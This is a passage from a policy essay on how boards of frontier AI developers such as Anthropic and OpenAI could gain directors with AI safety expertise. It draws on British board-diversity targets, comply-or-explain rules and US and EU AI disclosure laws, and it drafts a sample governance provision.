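That left six directors. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) read the company's charter and, in the post *Anthropic's corporate structure*, worked out who had elected each of them. The Trust had elected Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan. Ordinary shareholders had elected Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, and investors with preferred shares had apparently elected Yasmin Razavi, a venture capitalist.

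A vote split along those lines would tie three to three. Under the charter that loops read, the chief executive breaks a tie as long as he is a director and has no conflict of interest in the vote. The majority that Anthropic announced in April lasted about a month, after which Dario Amodei would have had the deciding vote in any such split. loops expected Anthropic to amend the charter again just before the listing, so the tie-break rule may have changed since.

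Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, a profile of Narasimhan, still listed only six directors in early November. Leaving a seat empty for six months looks careless at a company that relied on this structure to sell shares to the public, although a rushed appointment could be worse. The vacancy is campaigners' best opening at either company. The Trust could appoint an AI safety specialist now without removing anyone or winning a shareholder vote, which would raise Anthropic's strict count from none of six to one of seven.

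### A controlled company and its committees

Anthropic is a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules because the Trust can elect most of its board. Controlled companies are exempt from the requirement that independent directors choose board nominees. The Standard reported that Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, an executive who also chairs the board, on its nominating and corporate governance committee. She therefore helps choose the directors who oversee her and her brother.

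There is a case for this arrangement, because the founders know what the company needs and Daniela Amodei has as much reason as anyone to want directors who understand the mission. However, Nasdaq permits it but does not require it. Anthropic could replace her on the committee with an outside director without changing any share class, so this is an easier request than most.

The safety and risk committee has two members, Narasimhan and Liddell. Only one counts in the broad version, and neither counts in the strict one. Their careers suggest other reasons for choosing them. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board* (2026) noted that Liddell played a key role in taking General Motors public, which is useful experience for a company about to sell shares. Narasimhan knows how to get medicines through trials and regulatory review, and Anthropic is expanding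 in drug discovery. According to Financial Express, it bought the biotechnology start-up Coefficient Bio for $400 million in stock the month he joined.

Those plans make it more important to check Narasimhan's independence. Novartis, which he runs, could become a large customer of Anthropic's drug-discovery business or a competitor to it. In either case, he would have an interest in Anthropic's products apart from their safety.

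Anthropic's board has one member with AI safety expertise, Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the influential 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. He does not count as an independent director because he is the company's chief executive. If he tells the committee that a dangerous-capability test went well, Narasimhan and Liddell cannot judge that claim from experience, because neither has ever run such a test.

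### The trustees and their expertise

The choice of directors depends on who the trustees are. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* described five trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The October prospectus names the same four fields.

The Trust had four members after its latest appointment, which Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported in October:

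- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative.
- Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.
- Ben Bernanke, who joined in July, is a former chair of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank.
- Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard astrophysicist whose work helped show that the universe's expansion is accelerating.

The fifth place has been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become an Anthropic executive.

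Shah is an obvious match for social enterprise, Fontaine for national security and Bernanke for public policy, but no trustee is an obvious match for AI safety. After reading the prospectus, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was one of the original trustees but left in 2024 to work for the US government.

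When it announced Bernanke's appointment, Anthropic (2026) said it wants trustees with expertise in a wide range of areas. Daniela Amodei said his judgement would help the company anticipate how AI affects workers and economies. She praised Stubbs for following the evidence "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom of the field", and Shah cited Stubbs's experience leading large scientific collaborations. Stubbs also belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence and technology, and has written about whether other researchers can reproduce work done with AI.

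These are serious people, and selecting directors is a different job from testing models. A hospital's trustees can hire a good surgeon without knowing how to operate, if they take advice. An economist who handled a financial crisis may also be better than a safety researcher at standing up to a confident chief executive.

Besides selecting directors, the trustees often attend board meetings and advise on policy and safety, the reporter Cory Weinberg wrote, citing a person familiar with the matter. They earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year for this. Anthropic must also notify the Trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, according to loops. A trustee who understood the model could respond much faster.

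The Trust's appointments also support Mowshowitz's criticism. The Trust is known or believed to have chosen four of the directors who were on the board this spring, and none of them had worked in AI safety. Bernanke and Stubbs joined the Trust after those appointments, so the vacant board seat will be the first that all four current trustees fill together. Their choice will be a much better basis for judging the group than their biographies are.

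The Trust's authority also has limits. Under the prospectus, the Trust "generally" has the power to elect and remove its directors. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. Before the listing, loops found nothing in the company's charter that would let other shareholders overrule the Trust, and inferred that the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published, must contain such a provision. A campaign that persuaded the trustees but alarmed the founders and employees might therefore win the seat but weaken the Trust.

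### Founder control at Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

Founder control is common among the companies that own AI developers, usually because the founders' shares carry more votes than everyone else's. Suppose a company has 100 shares and its founder holds 13. If her shares carry ten votes each and the others carry one, she has 130 of the 217 votes, or 60%.

Mark Zuckerberg has this kind of control at Meta, where Weinberg reported that he holds more than half of the votes with less than 15% of the shares. At Google's parent, Alphabet, founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin have long held a majority of the votes together through shares with ten votes each, but neither can decide an election alone. SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI developer xAI, gave Musk supervoting shares before it went public in June 2026.

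Anthropic's founders have less control than Zuckerberg over who sits on the board, because they don't vote on the Trust's four seats. Like him, they can defeat any ordinary shareholder proposal. Microsoft is the exception among the large listed companies, because each share carries one vote and no founder or family holds anything near a majority.

A large investor can also have little say in choosing directors. When OpenAI completed its restructuring, Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI Group and the Foundation held 26%, but the Foundation appoints every director. Amazon and Google each own more than $100 billion of Anthropic at the offer price, but Anthropic created its non-voting Class N stock mainly for partners like them.

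Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX are listed, so they must tell shareholders who their directors are and which are independent. Two assessors could apply the strict and broad tests to the directors' biographies in a few days. Mistral, in France, and DeepSeek, in China, are private and have no such duty.

### Whom to persuade

The people who matter at each company are few, and several of them can act without asking anyone else.

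| Board | Who can decide | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | Six of its 11 directors | Another safety-qualified director when a seat opens |
| OpenAI Group | The same Foundation directors | A strict-count director with a vote |
| Anthropic, Trust's seats | The four trustees | A safety specialist in the vacant seat |
| Anthropic, other seats | Any four of the seven founders in Founder LLC | A safety-qualified nominee when a seat comes up |
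| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | A safety-qualified nominee |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin together | A safety-qualified nominee |
| SpaceX, owner of xAI | Elon Musk | A safety-qualified nominee |
| Microsoft | Its directors, and the large funds that vote on them | A safety-qualified nominee |
| Mistral | Founders and major investors, on terms that are not public | Publication of the board's membership and who appoints it |
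| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, its founder | The same publication |

At OpenAI, Taylor is the natural first person to approach because he chairs both boards. When he welcomed Christiano, he said that Christiano's technical judgement would strengthen the board's oversight, so a campaigner can reasonably ask why the company's own board should do without it. Approaching OpenAI's investors is less promising because they cannot elect directors.

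Anthropic's trustees need to be persuaded both to fill the board seat with a specialist and to choose a specialist as the fifth trustee, who would then help choose directors for years. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect new trustees, according to loops, so the four in office control both decisions. Someone who already knows Shah, the chair, could raise both in one conversation.

At companies under founder control, a shareholder vote cannot force a change, but it can still show how much support the change has among other shareholders. Suppose 30% of all the votes at Anthropic support a resolution asking for a safety-qualified director, and Founder LLC opposes it. The resolution fails by a wide margin, but it has the support of about three-fifths of the 49.9% of votes that Founder LLC does not control. Campaigners should publish the three-fifths figure, because founders who hope to raise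 more money have some reason to care what their other shareholders want.

Microsoft's directors have more to fear from a vote because shareholders there can defeat them. The large fund managers hold the biggest blocks of stock and vote at thousands of companies, so they are more likely to support a short written standard they can apply elsewhere than a campaign for one candidate.

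## Pressing with voluntary targets

A few dozen people choose the directors of the main AI developers, and most of them can ignore a private letter. A voluntary target makes the same request of all of them in public. No law backs the target, so it works only if they want to avoid appearing at the bottom of a published list or fear something worse.

A number and a date let outsiders judge whether a company has met the target. A named sponsor, preferably someone the directors already respect, writes to the companies that are behind and answers their excuses. Publishing the results every year gives journalists a story when a company misses the target. A credible threat of something stronger, usually a law, gives companies that dislike the target a reason to meet it. A promise to "strengthen the board's safety expertise over time" has none of these parts, and nobody could show that a company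 had broken it.

### Women on British boards

The best-documented voluntary targets are Britain's for women on company boards. In 2011, women held 9.5% of the board seats in the FTSE 350, roughly the 350 largest companies on the London Stock Exchange, and 152 of those boards had no women. The government asked Mervyn Davies, a former bank chairman and trade minister, to review the problem. He set a target for the FTSE 100, the hundred largest companies, and two later reviews raised the target and extended it to all 350.

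| Review | Starting point | Target for women's share of seats | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davies, 2011–2015 | 12.5% in the FTSE 100, 9.5% in the FTSE 350 | 25% in the FTSE 100 by 2015 | 26% in the FTSE 100, 22% in the FTSE 350 |
| Hampton-Alexander, 2016–2020 | 22% in the FTSE 350 | 33% in the FTSE 350 by the end of 2020 | 34% |
| FTSE Women Leaders, 2021–2025 | 38% in the FTSE 350 | 40% in the FTSE 350 by the end of 2025 | 40% in 2022, 43% in 2025 |

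The FTSE Women Leaders Review's latest annual report, *Achieving Gender Balance* (2026), shows that the number of all-male boards in the FTSE 350 fell from 152 to 15 by 2015 and to zero by 2020.

All three reviews had government support, but business people led them. The reports rank companies by name, so a chair can see which competitors are ahead. Davies also enlisted others who influence appointments. Search firms, which draw up shortlists, adopted a voluntary code of conduct, and he asked investors to press companies for progress. Legal & General's fund arm, one of the largest owners of British shares, later voted against the chairs of some companies with too few women.

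Helena Morrissey, a fund manager, founded the 30% Club in 2010 and recruited chairs of large companies who publicly supported a goal of 30% women on boards. Chairs were a good choice of members because a chair usually leads the search for new directors and is more likely to listen to another chair than to a campaigner.

Davies also warned that the government might have to impose stronger measures if companies did not respond, and Norway had already moved from a voluntary goal to a quota. In 2012, the European Commission proposed a law that would have set a 40% goal for the non-executive seats of large listed companies across the EU. The British government opposed it, and chairs who also disliked it had good reason to make Davies's voluntary targets work.

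The EU adopted its law only in 2022, after Britain had left. Women's share of British seats kept rising even after the 2016 referendum made an EU quota increasingly unlikely. The threat of a quota may therefore have mattered most at the start, before investors and other chairs came to treat the target as normal. The 40% target now has some formal backing because the UK Listing Rules include it on a comply-or-explain basis, according to Glass Lewis' *Gender Diversity on the Boards of the FTSE 350* (2026).

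The co-chairs of the latest review concluded that "progress does not require mandates". They have a stake in that conclusion, and their evidence is that women gained board seats over time, which also happened in countries without a national target. Britain ranks second among the G7 countries in their review, behind France, which has a quota. The ranking leaves out Italy, which also has a quota, because comparable data were missing. However, the French figure covers only 40 companies, so Britain's achievement is broader.

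### Slow progress among executives

Of the 1,262 women on FTSE 350 boards, 1,172 are non-executives, who do not run the company and typically work for it part-time. Women hold 49.5% of non-executive seats but only 15.4% of executive ones, and 8% of the companies have a woman as chief executive. In the FTSE 250, the smaller companies in the index, women's share of executive seats has stayed between 11% and just over 12% since 2020.

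Companies could meet the target without changing their management. Non-executives hold about 80% of FTSE 350 board seats, so a typical board that splits its non-executive seats evenly between men and women reaches 40% (0.8 × 0.5) with no women executives. These seats are also easier to fill, since a company can recruit from anywhere and doesn't have to promote someone over a colleague.

This is mildly encouraging for AI safety, where the aim is to change the independent directors. But another of the review's recommendations suggests a risk in offering companies a choice. The recommendation was for each company to have a woman in at least one of four posts: chair, senior independent director (an outside director who acts as a second point of contact for shareholders), chief executive or finance director. Between 2021 and 2025, women's share of senior independent director posts rose from 34%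 to 61%, but their share of chairs rose only from 14% to 17%, and of chief executives from 6% to 8%.

Companies mostly took the easiest option, so if a target for AI developers accepted either a safety-qualified director or a safety adviser to the board, most would probably hire an adviser. OpenAI Group already has two AI safety specialists as board observers, so a target should count only directors who can vote.

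The British figures have also begun to slip. The share of FTSE 350 companies with boards at least 40% female fell from 73% in 2024 to 69% in 2025, while the share below 33% doubled from 6% to 12%. About six in ten new board appointments still go to men. If that continues, and men and women serve for similar periods, women's share of seats will gradually fall from 43% towards 40%. An annual report on AI boards should therefore list the year's appointments as well as the totals, and it should continue after the deadline.

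OpenAI, Mistral and DeepSeek have more in common with another group in the review, Britain's 50 largest private companies. The 50 companies have had the same 40% target and the same annual publication since 2022, but women's share of their board seats fell from 32% that year to 30% in 2025. Women hold a much larger share of their executive seats than in the FTSE 350, and four years is a short time to test a target. Still, these companies do not face a public shareholder vote on their directors, which may partly explain why the target has had so little effect.

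### The White House Accord

In September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of checks. Companies are to control what their models can do, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this.

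The committee is to receive reports from the auditors and the people running the controls, and to ensure that the company fixes any problems they identify. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quoted the clause, which does not define "independent" or require the company to publish the members' names. It also sets no qualifications for members, so a company could comply by appointing people with no safety expertise.

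Anthropic's safety and risk committee, made up of a drug company's chief executive and a former finance chief, appears to satisfy the clause already. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which includes two AI safety specialists, appears to satisfy it equally.

The accord set no timetable for the board committees, but the companies agreed on one with Trump's AI task force on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that each company "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review its compliance. The companies also agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by the end of December. These dates are useful, although a single meeting is a modest target.

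A threat of legislation is harder to find. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* quotes the signatories as accepting that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". But Trump, who called the accord "morally binding", has resisted calls for new AI safety rules and told reporters that the companies should police themselves. A company that ignored the accord would risk embarrassing him, which matters, but it would have little reason to expect a law from him. A later president or Congress might be more willing to legislate.

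The accord also leaves out Microsoft and Amazon. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

Campaigners could still build on it. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that they had not settled on a common auditor or testing method. At one of these meetings, the signatories could adopt a qualification for committee members without renegotiating the accord, such as requiring at least one member to have tested AI systems for dangerous abilities or developed protections against them. Companies that have not yet formed their committees must choose members soon, and influencing that choice is easier than replacing a member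 later.

### Shareholder proposals and proxy advisers

At a listed company, an investor who has held enough stock for long enough can put a proposed target to a shareholder vote at the annual meeting, though the result is usually advisory. US rules let a company exclude a proposal that tries to put a specific person on the board or questions a nominee's competence. A proposal is less likely to be excluded if it asks the board to adopt a policy, such as publishing how many directors meet a stated standard of AI safety experience and setting a date for having two who do.

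Investors have already used such votes to press companies on AI. In December 2023, about a fifth of the votes at Microsoft supported a proposal from the investment firm Arjuna Capital for a report on AI and misinformation. In 2024, Amazon's shareholders rejected a proposal from the AFL-CIO, a federation of American trade unions, for a new board committee to oversee AI. A request for a report is easier to support than a request to change the board, because a fund manager can want more information without claiming to know how the company should organise itself. At Alphabet and Meta, the founders' votes can defeat either kind of proposal.

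Many funds take advice on these votes from proxy advisers, which study company ballots and recommend how to vote. The two largest are ISS and Glass Lewis. In its 2025 US guidelines, Glass Lewis suggested that boards could fill gaps in their knowledge of AI by training directors or appointing experts. But it would generally consider opposing directors only if poor oversight of AI had caused material harm to shareholders.

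That is a poor trigger for preventing disasters, because it comes after the harm and does not cover harm to everyone else. Glass Lewis has also announced that from 2027 it will stop offering a single house view on how to vote and will instead help clients apply their own policies. Persuading one adviser will then matter less, so campaigners will have to approach the large funds directly.

### How many seats to ask for

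An overall percentage makes sense for British boards because there are hundreds of them, even though each is small. It works badly for a handful of AI developers. One seat is 14.3% of Anthropic's seven-member board, 11.1% of OpenAI Group's nine and 9.1% of the OpenAI Foundation's 11.

Suppose the target were 10%. One safety-qualified director would be enough for Anthropic or OpenAI Group, but the Foundation would need two because one would leave it less than a percentage point short. A ten-member board with one specialist would meet the target but would miss it if it added a good accountant. It could then comply again by removing the accountant, without gaining any safety expertise.

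A number of seats avoids this. A reasonable first target for each developer would be:

- By the end of 2027, the board has at least two voting directors who meet the broad test, and at least one of them also meets the strict test.
- At least one director who meets the strict test sits on the safety committee that covers the company.

Asking for two experts avoids relying on just one and keeps some expertise on the board if one resigns. The table applies the first part of the target to the boards in the previous section, provisionally treating their outside directors as independent.

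| Board | Voting seats | Strict count | Broad count | Smallest change needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 11 | 2 | 4 | None |
| OpenAI Group | 9 | 0 | 2 | One director who meets the strict test |
| Anthropic | 7, one vacant | 0 | 1 | One director who meets the strict test |

OpenAI already meets the second part. Anthropic could meet both parts with a single appointment, if the new director also joined its safety committee.

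The British reviews started with a target that companies could reach, then raised it. Asking each company for one appointment would also be a modest start, though some campaigners will think it too little. In a second stage, campaigners could ask for two directors who meet the strict test by 2030, and for safety-qualified directors to make up a majority of the safety committee.

A company could weaken a target for a fixed number of directors by enlarging its board. Two directors are 28.6% of a board of seven but only 14.3% of a board of 14, so the annual report should give the board's size next to the count. The target should also allow about six months to replace a director who leaves, so that the company doesn't appoint the first qualified person available.

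### What Britain had that AI lacks

The first difference is the number of companies. Once most of the FTSE 350 had appointed women, the remaining boards looked odd, and they had hundreds of examples to copy. There are perhaps eight or ten frontier developers, and they differ in ownership, size and country. If two refuse, they can claim that there is no norm to follow. Having so few companies does make monitoring easier, since one person could check every board and telephone every chair.

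Competition also makes this target harder for AI developers to accept. Appointing a woman did not put a British retailer at a disadvantage to its rivals, but an AI developer may worry that a safety specialist will vote to delay a model while a competitor releases one. Announcing the appointments together, perhaps through the accord's regular meetings, would reduce that worry.

Ownership is a bigger obstacle. Many large British companies have dispersed owners, so a few big funds can put real pressure on a company by voting against its chair. At several AI developers, founders or a trust can outvote such funds, and OpenAI's directors do not answer to shareholders at all. The sponsor of an AI target therefore needs personal standing with the founders, trustees and directors in control, as Davies and Morrissey had with company chairs. A respected former chief executive or technical founder would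 probably do better than a campaign group.

Britain also had a large pool of candidates, whereas few people have two years of direct work on AI safety and no disqualifying tie to a developer. But two directors at each of eight companies makes only 16 people, at least eight of whom must meet the strict test, compared with the 1,262 women now on FTSE 350 boards. A shortage of candidates is therefore a weak excuse for missing the target, although finding eight who are both independent and willing will take work.

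Companies would have a strong incentive to stretch the meaning of "safety experience", whereas the British reviews could count women with little dispute. Someone outside the companies should therefore count the directors who qualify, using a published test, and show each board its result before publishing it so that the board can correct factual mistakes.

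## Requiring companies to comply or explain

Under a comply-or-explain rule, a company can still choose not to appoint a director with safety expertise, but it must say so publicly and give its reasons. If the target is voluntary, a company that misses it can ignore requests to explain why.

The mechanism consists of a standard, a disclosure, a reader able to judge it and a consequence if the explanation is poor. The insurer Admiral provides an example. Under Britain's governance code, the chair of a listed company should leave within nine years of joining the board. In 2021, Admiral's chair, Annette Court, passed that limit. The company's annual report named the provision it had not met and explained that a founder had just stepped down as chief executive, so the board wanted continuity while his successor settled in. Court would leave by March 2024. Shareholders could judge the explanation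 and vote her off the board if they found it poor. At that year's annual meeting, 99.93% of the votes supported her.

### Britain's code since 1992

Sir Adrian Cadbury, a former chairman of the chocolate company, led the committee that introduced "comply or explain" in 1992, after scandals at Maxwell Communications, the conglomerate Polly Peck and the bank BCCI. *Essays in Corporate Finance* (Arcot, 2007) contrasts this response with America's Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Cadbury preferred a voluntary code because he thought a single rule for every company would encourage them to follow its letter and neglect its spirit.

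The duty to explain became more demanding over the next few years, according to Board Agenda, a governance magazine. The Cadbury Report called for companies to give "reasons" for a departure. In 1995, the Greenbury Report called for them to "explain and justify" it, and in 1998 the Hampel Report recommended that explanations reflect a company's special circumstances. The Combined Code brought this work together the same year, and the stock exchange's listing rules incorporated it that December.

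The current UK Corporate Governance Code took effect on 1 January 2025. Its broad principles are compulsory, while its more specific provisions apply on a comply-or-explain basis. One provision is that at least half the board, excluding the chair, should be independent. A company can depart from this without breaking the listing rules if it discloses the departure and explains why. Shareholders then decide whether the reason is good enough.

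The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which writes the code, says in *Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting* (2026) that a company explaining non-compliance should describe the background, justify its alternative arrangement, and set out any risks and what it is doing about them. The company should also state whether and when it will comply, in language that readers can follow.

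### What companies actually write

In *Corporate governance in the UK*, Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2010) followed 245 large non-financial companies from 1998 to 2004. Compliance rose steadily, but companies that departed from the code often gave stock explanations. In an earlier version of the study, *Corporate Governance in the UK*, Faure-Grimaud, Arcot and Bruno (2005) reported that companies gave no reason for 17% of their departures.

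The researchers counted an explanation as specific if it contained facts about the company that a reader could check. For most of the eight provisions they examined, typically two in ten departures had no explanation, six had a general one and two had a specific one. Arcot's thesis sorted the same data differently and classed half of the explanations given as standard and uninformative. The share of explanations judged to be decent therefore depends partly on the assessor's criteria.

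Some explanations are easy to classify as generic or specific. In 1999, Reuters had no senior independent director because it considered "such an appointment to be unnecessary at present". Rentokil Initial defended its directors' long contracts as in the company's best interests. Any company could have given either explanation. BBA, an industrial group, also lacked a senior independent director, but it explained that three non-executives had joined within the past year and that the board needed time to settle before making the appointment.

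Companies did not get much better at explaining their departures as they gained practice. Shrives and Brennan (2015), in *A typology for exploring the quality of explanations*, counted 537 departures and 438 explanations among FTSE 350 companies in 2004/5, and 253 departures and 208 explanations in 2011/12. The number of departures more than halved, but if each explanation covered one departure, companies left about 18% unexplained in both periods.

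The FRC's reviews, each of about 100 companies, show that some companies also conceal departures. In 2020, 58 companies claimed full compliance, but the FRC found that most of them had failed to disclose at least one departure. One provision asks companies to align executives' pension contributions with those of other staff. Among companies that had not done so, only 16% disclosed this in 2020 and 43% a year later, according to the FRC's *Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2021).

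More companies disclosed departures the next year, but few explained them well. The FRC's *Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2022) reported that 73 companies had disclosed a departure, and the regulator considered only four explanations to be of good quality. Some companies gave no reason, and others only promised to comply by a later date.

In the FRC's *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025), the number of companies disclosing a departure had fallen to 25 out of 100. Much of the fall came from pensions, where 30 companies reported a departure in 2022 and three did in 2025. The FRC was also more positive about the explanations, although it still found some narrow and unclear. One company had replaced an outside review of its board with an anonymous questionnaire, which it considered sufficient to encourage honest answers. It did not say when the last outside review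 took place or when the next would.

The FRC partly blames investors for box-ticking by companies, because they treat any departure from the code as a failure. The FRC has an interest in defending a system it runs, but its complaint is plausible. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues found that companies tended to repeat the same explanation year after year until they suddenly complied. They concluded that shareholders pressed for compliance and took little notice of the reasons companies gave for not complying.

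### Investors who stop reading when profits are good

Investors may be even less demanding when a company is making them money. MacNeil and Li (2006), in *Comply or Explain*, studied FTSE 100 companies that repeatedly departed from the code and found a "prima facie link" between a company's share price performance and investors' tolerance of its departures. Investors seemed to rely on the share price to avoid the harder job of comparing the company's arrangements with the code's. This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from a small group of companies and does not establish that the share price caused the tolerance.

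The supermarket chain Morrisons fits the pattern. It had no non-executive directors and no audit committee, and it departed from six of the eight provisions that Faure-Grimaud and colleagues studied. Shareholders apparently tolerated this while the company did well. Then Morrisons bought a rival, Safeway, and in July 2004 issued the first profit warning in its 106-year history. Three more warnings followed. The company appointed its first non-executive director in March 2005 and four more by September.

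Those shareholders may have missed useful information. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues compared two imaginary portfolios, one of companies that complied or gave specific reasons and another of companies that gave vague reasons or none. The first returned 5% a year more, and the gap exceeded 12% after adjusting for companies' size and valuation, though not for momentum, the tendency of rising shares to keep rising. Even if the gap is real, a vague explanation is more likely a sign of bad management than a cause of low returns.

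Morrisons' shareholders acted only after they had lost money. An AI developer's share price may stay high until a disaster happens, and at several developers the shareholders could not force a change. An AI version of comply-or-explain therefore needs someone other than shareholders, probably a regulator, to review the explanations, with some power to reject bad ones.

### Canada's open question and Britain's 40%

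Comply-or-explain rules normally set a level for companies to meet, but Canada adopted a version without one. Since the end of 2014, most companies on the Toronto Stock Exchange have had to disclose how many of their directors are women and whether they have a policy and a target for women on the board. A company that lacks either must explain why. Companies often say that they choose directors on merit, which is hard to dispute and reveals almost nothing.

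Women's share of board seats in the Canadian regulators' annual reviews nevertheless rose from 11% in 2015 to 29% in 2024. This increase of two percentage points a year almost exactly matches that of the FTSE 350 under its voluntary targets. The comparison is rough, because many of the Canadian companies are smaller and they started from a lower base. But it suggests that steady progress does not require a common national target, at least when investors and the press are also paying attention.

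Britain added diversity targets to its listing rules in 2022. Companies must report whether women make up at least 40% of the board, whether a woman holds at least one of four senior posts and whether at least one director comes from an ethnic minority. A company that misses any of these targets must explain why. Companies must also publish their figures in a standard table so that outsiders can compare them easily.

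The rule cannot have caused most of the rise in Britain, since the FTSE 350 reached 40% in the year the rule was introduced. It may help keep companies at that level. When some boards fell back below 40% in 2025, they had to explain why to their shareholders.

For AI developers, it is worth stating the level of safety expertise a board is expected to have. If a developer only had to describe its board's safety expertise, it could write at length about its directors' general judgment without disclosing that none of them had ever tested a model.

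### Two attempts in the United States

In March 2022, the SEC proposed that listed companies name any director with cybersecurity expertise and describe that expertise. The proposal was weaker than the SEC's rule on audit committee financial experts, because a company with no cybersecurity expert would not have had to explain why. Companies still objected that the requirement would push them to recruit specialists from a small pool.

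The SEC dropped the idea from its final rule in July 2023. It accepted that managers largely design a company's cybersecurity, and that directors with broad experience of risk and strategy can often oversee it without being specialists. The final rule instead requires companies to describe the board's oversight of cybersecurity risk and the relevant expertise of the managers responsible.

AI developers would use the same argument against a rule on safety expertise, but it is weaker in their case. It is fair for a supermarket, whose board oversees cybersecurity as one risk among dozens and can buy much the same defences as its competitors. A frontier developer creates the risk itself and may be the first company to face it, so its directors have fewer outsiders to copy.

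Nasdaq got further with a rule, approved by the SEC in 2021, that required most companies on the exchange to have at least two diverse directors or explain why they did not. One was to be a woman and the other a member of a racial or ethnic minority or an LGBTQ+ person. Nasdaq did not intend to judge the quality of the explanations, so a company could leave its board unchanged by publishing a sentence or two.

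In December 2024, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court in New Orleans, still struck down the SEC's approval of the rule by nine votes to eight. The majority held that the SEC can approve an exchange's rule only if it is related to the purposes of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, such as preventing fraud and manipulation. The majority found that giving investors more information about a board's diversity was not related to those purposes. The court did not decide whether the rule also violated the Constitution.

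The ruling matters for AI because Anthropic is now listed on Nasdaq. A new exchange rule on safety expertise would have a better claim to protect investors, since a serious accident could destroy much of the company's value. But judges who follow the ruling's narrow reading of the 1934 Act might reject the rule because an accident is not fraud. A state or EU law to protect the public would not depend on that act.

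### AI disclosures that could carry a provision

Three existing sets of rules require developers to disclose something about how they govern safety. Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show they meet their duties under the AI Act. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and its main duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and build the largest models. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, after amendments, closely resembles California's law.

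| | Requirement on governance | Main reader | Way to add a provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Assign oversight of severe risks, for example to "a specific committee of the management body in its supervisory function" or a suitable independent body | The EU's AI Office | Revise the code, or persuade signatories to go beyond it |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a framework that covers "internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes" | The public and the state's attorney general | Amend the law, or persuade a company to add the provision to its framework |
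| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a similar framework, including internal governance | The public and state officials | The same two routes as in California |

None of them requires a director to know anything about AI safety. The EU code comes closest to addressing the board, because it refers to "the management body in its supervisory function", the European legal term for the directors who oversee management. A committee of two directors with no safety expertise could still satisfy that clause. The code also limits what the public can read. Signatories send their full frameworks to the AI Office but need to publish only a summary, and only where doing so would help to assess or reduce the risks. Meta has refused to sign the code.

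California's law requires large developers to give staff an anonymous way to report dangers, and to share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. This gives the board a source of information that doesn't depend on the chief executive.

SB 53 also allows something close to comply-or-explain without new legislation. The law requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes, and the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. If Anthropic voluntarily added a promise about directors' expertise to its framework, the state might be able to enforce it. The company could later withdraw the promise, but if the change was material, it would have to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

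A million-dollar penalty is trivial to a company worth a trillion dollars, so compliance would depend mainly on companies wanting to avoid embarrassment. Companies might also respond by keeping their frameworks vague. Campaigners would do best to ask every developer for the same short provision, so that leaving it out would be noticeable.

### A provision and two explanations

The provision could use the test and the numbers from the earlier sections:

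> A frontier AI developer should have at least two independent, safety-qualified voting directors. At least one of them should have direct AI safety experience and sit on the committee that oversees safety. Each year, the developer must either publish these directors' names and qualifying experience or state which part of this provision it does not meet, why, what it is doing instead and when it will comply.

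Suppose a developer with seven directors has nobody who qualifies. An adequate explanation might read:

> We do not meet any part of this provision. Our two safety-qualified directors resigned in March, one to join a government testing centre and the other because of illness. None of our seven current directors qualifies. Until we replace them, two outside researchers, whose names and fees are on our website, will read the full safety report on every new model and advise the safety committee without managers present. They have no vote, so the committee could ignore them. To reduce that risk, we will publish any written objection they make within 30 days of a release. We have begun a search and will appoint two qualified directors by 30 September.

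The company admits the whole shortfall, describes a weakness in its own arrangement and sets a date. A reader can check the resignations and the researchers' names, and can look again on 1 October. The explanation might still be unpersuasive, especially if the company released three models over the summer, but its claims are specific enough to dispute.

An empty explanation might read:

> The board regularly reviews its composition and is satisfied that its members together have an appropriate balance of skills, experience and knowledge to oversee the safe development of AI. Safety is central to everything we do, and the board will keep this matter under review.

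In this statement, the company does not acknowledge that its board lacks an independent director with safety expertise. It could publish the same statement every year, whether the board had seven safety researchers or none. A regulator should treat the statement as a failure to explain and send it back.

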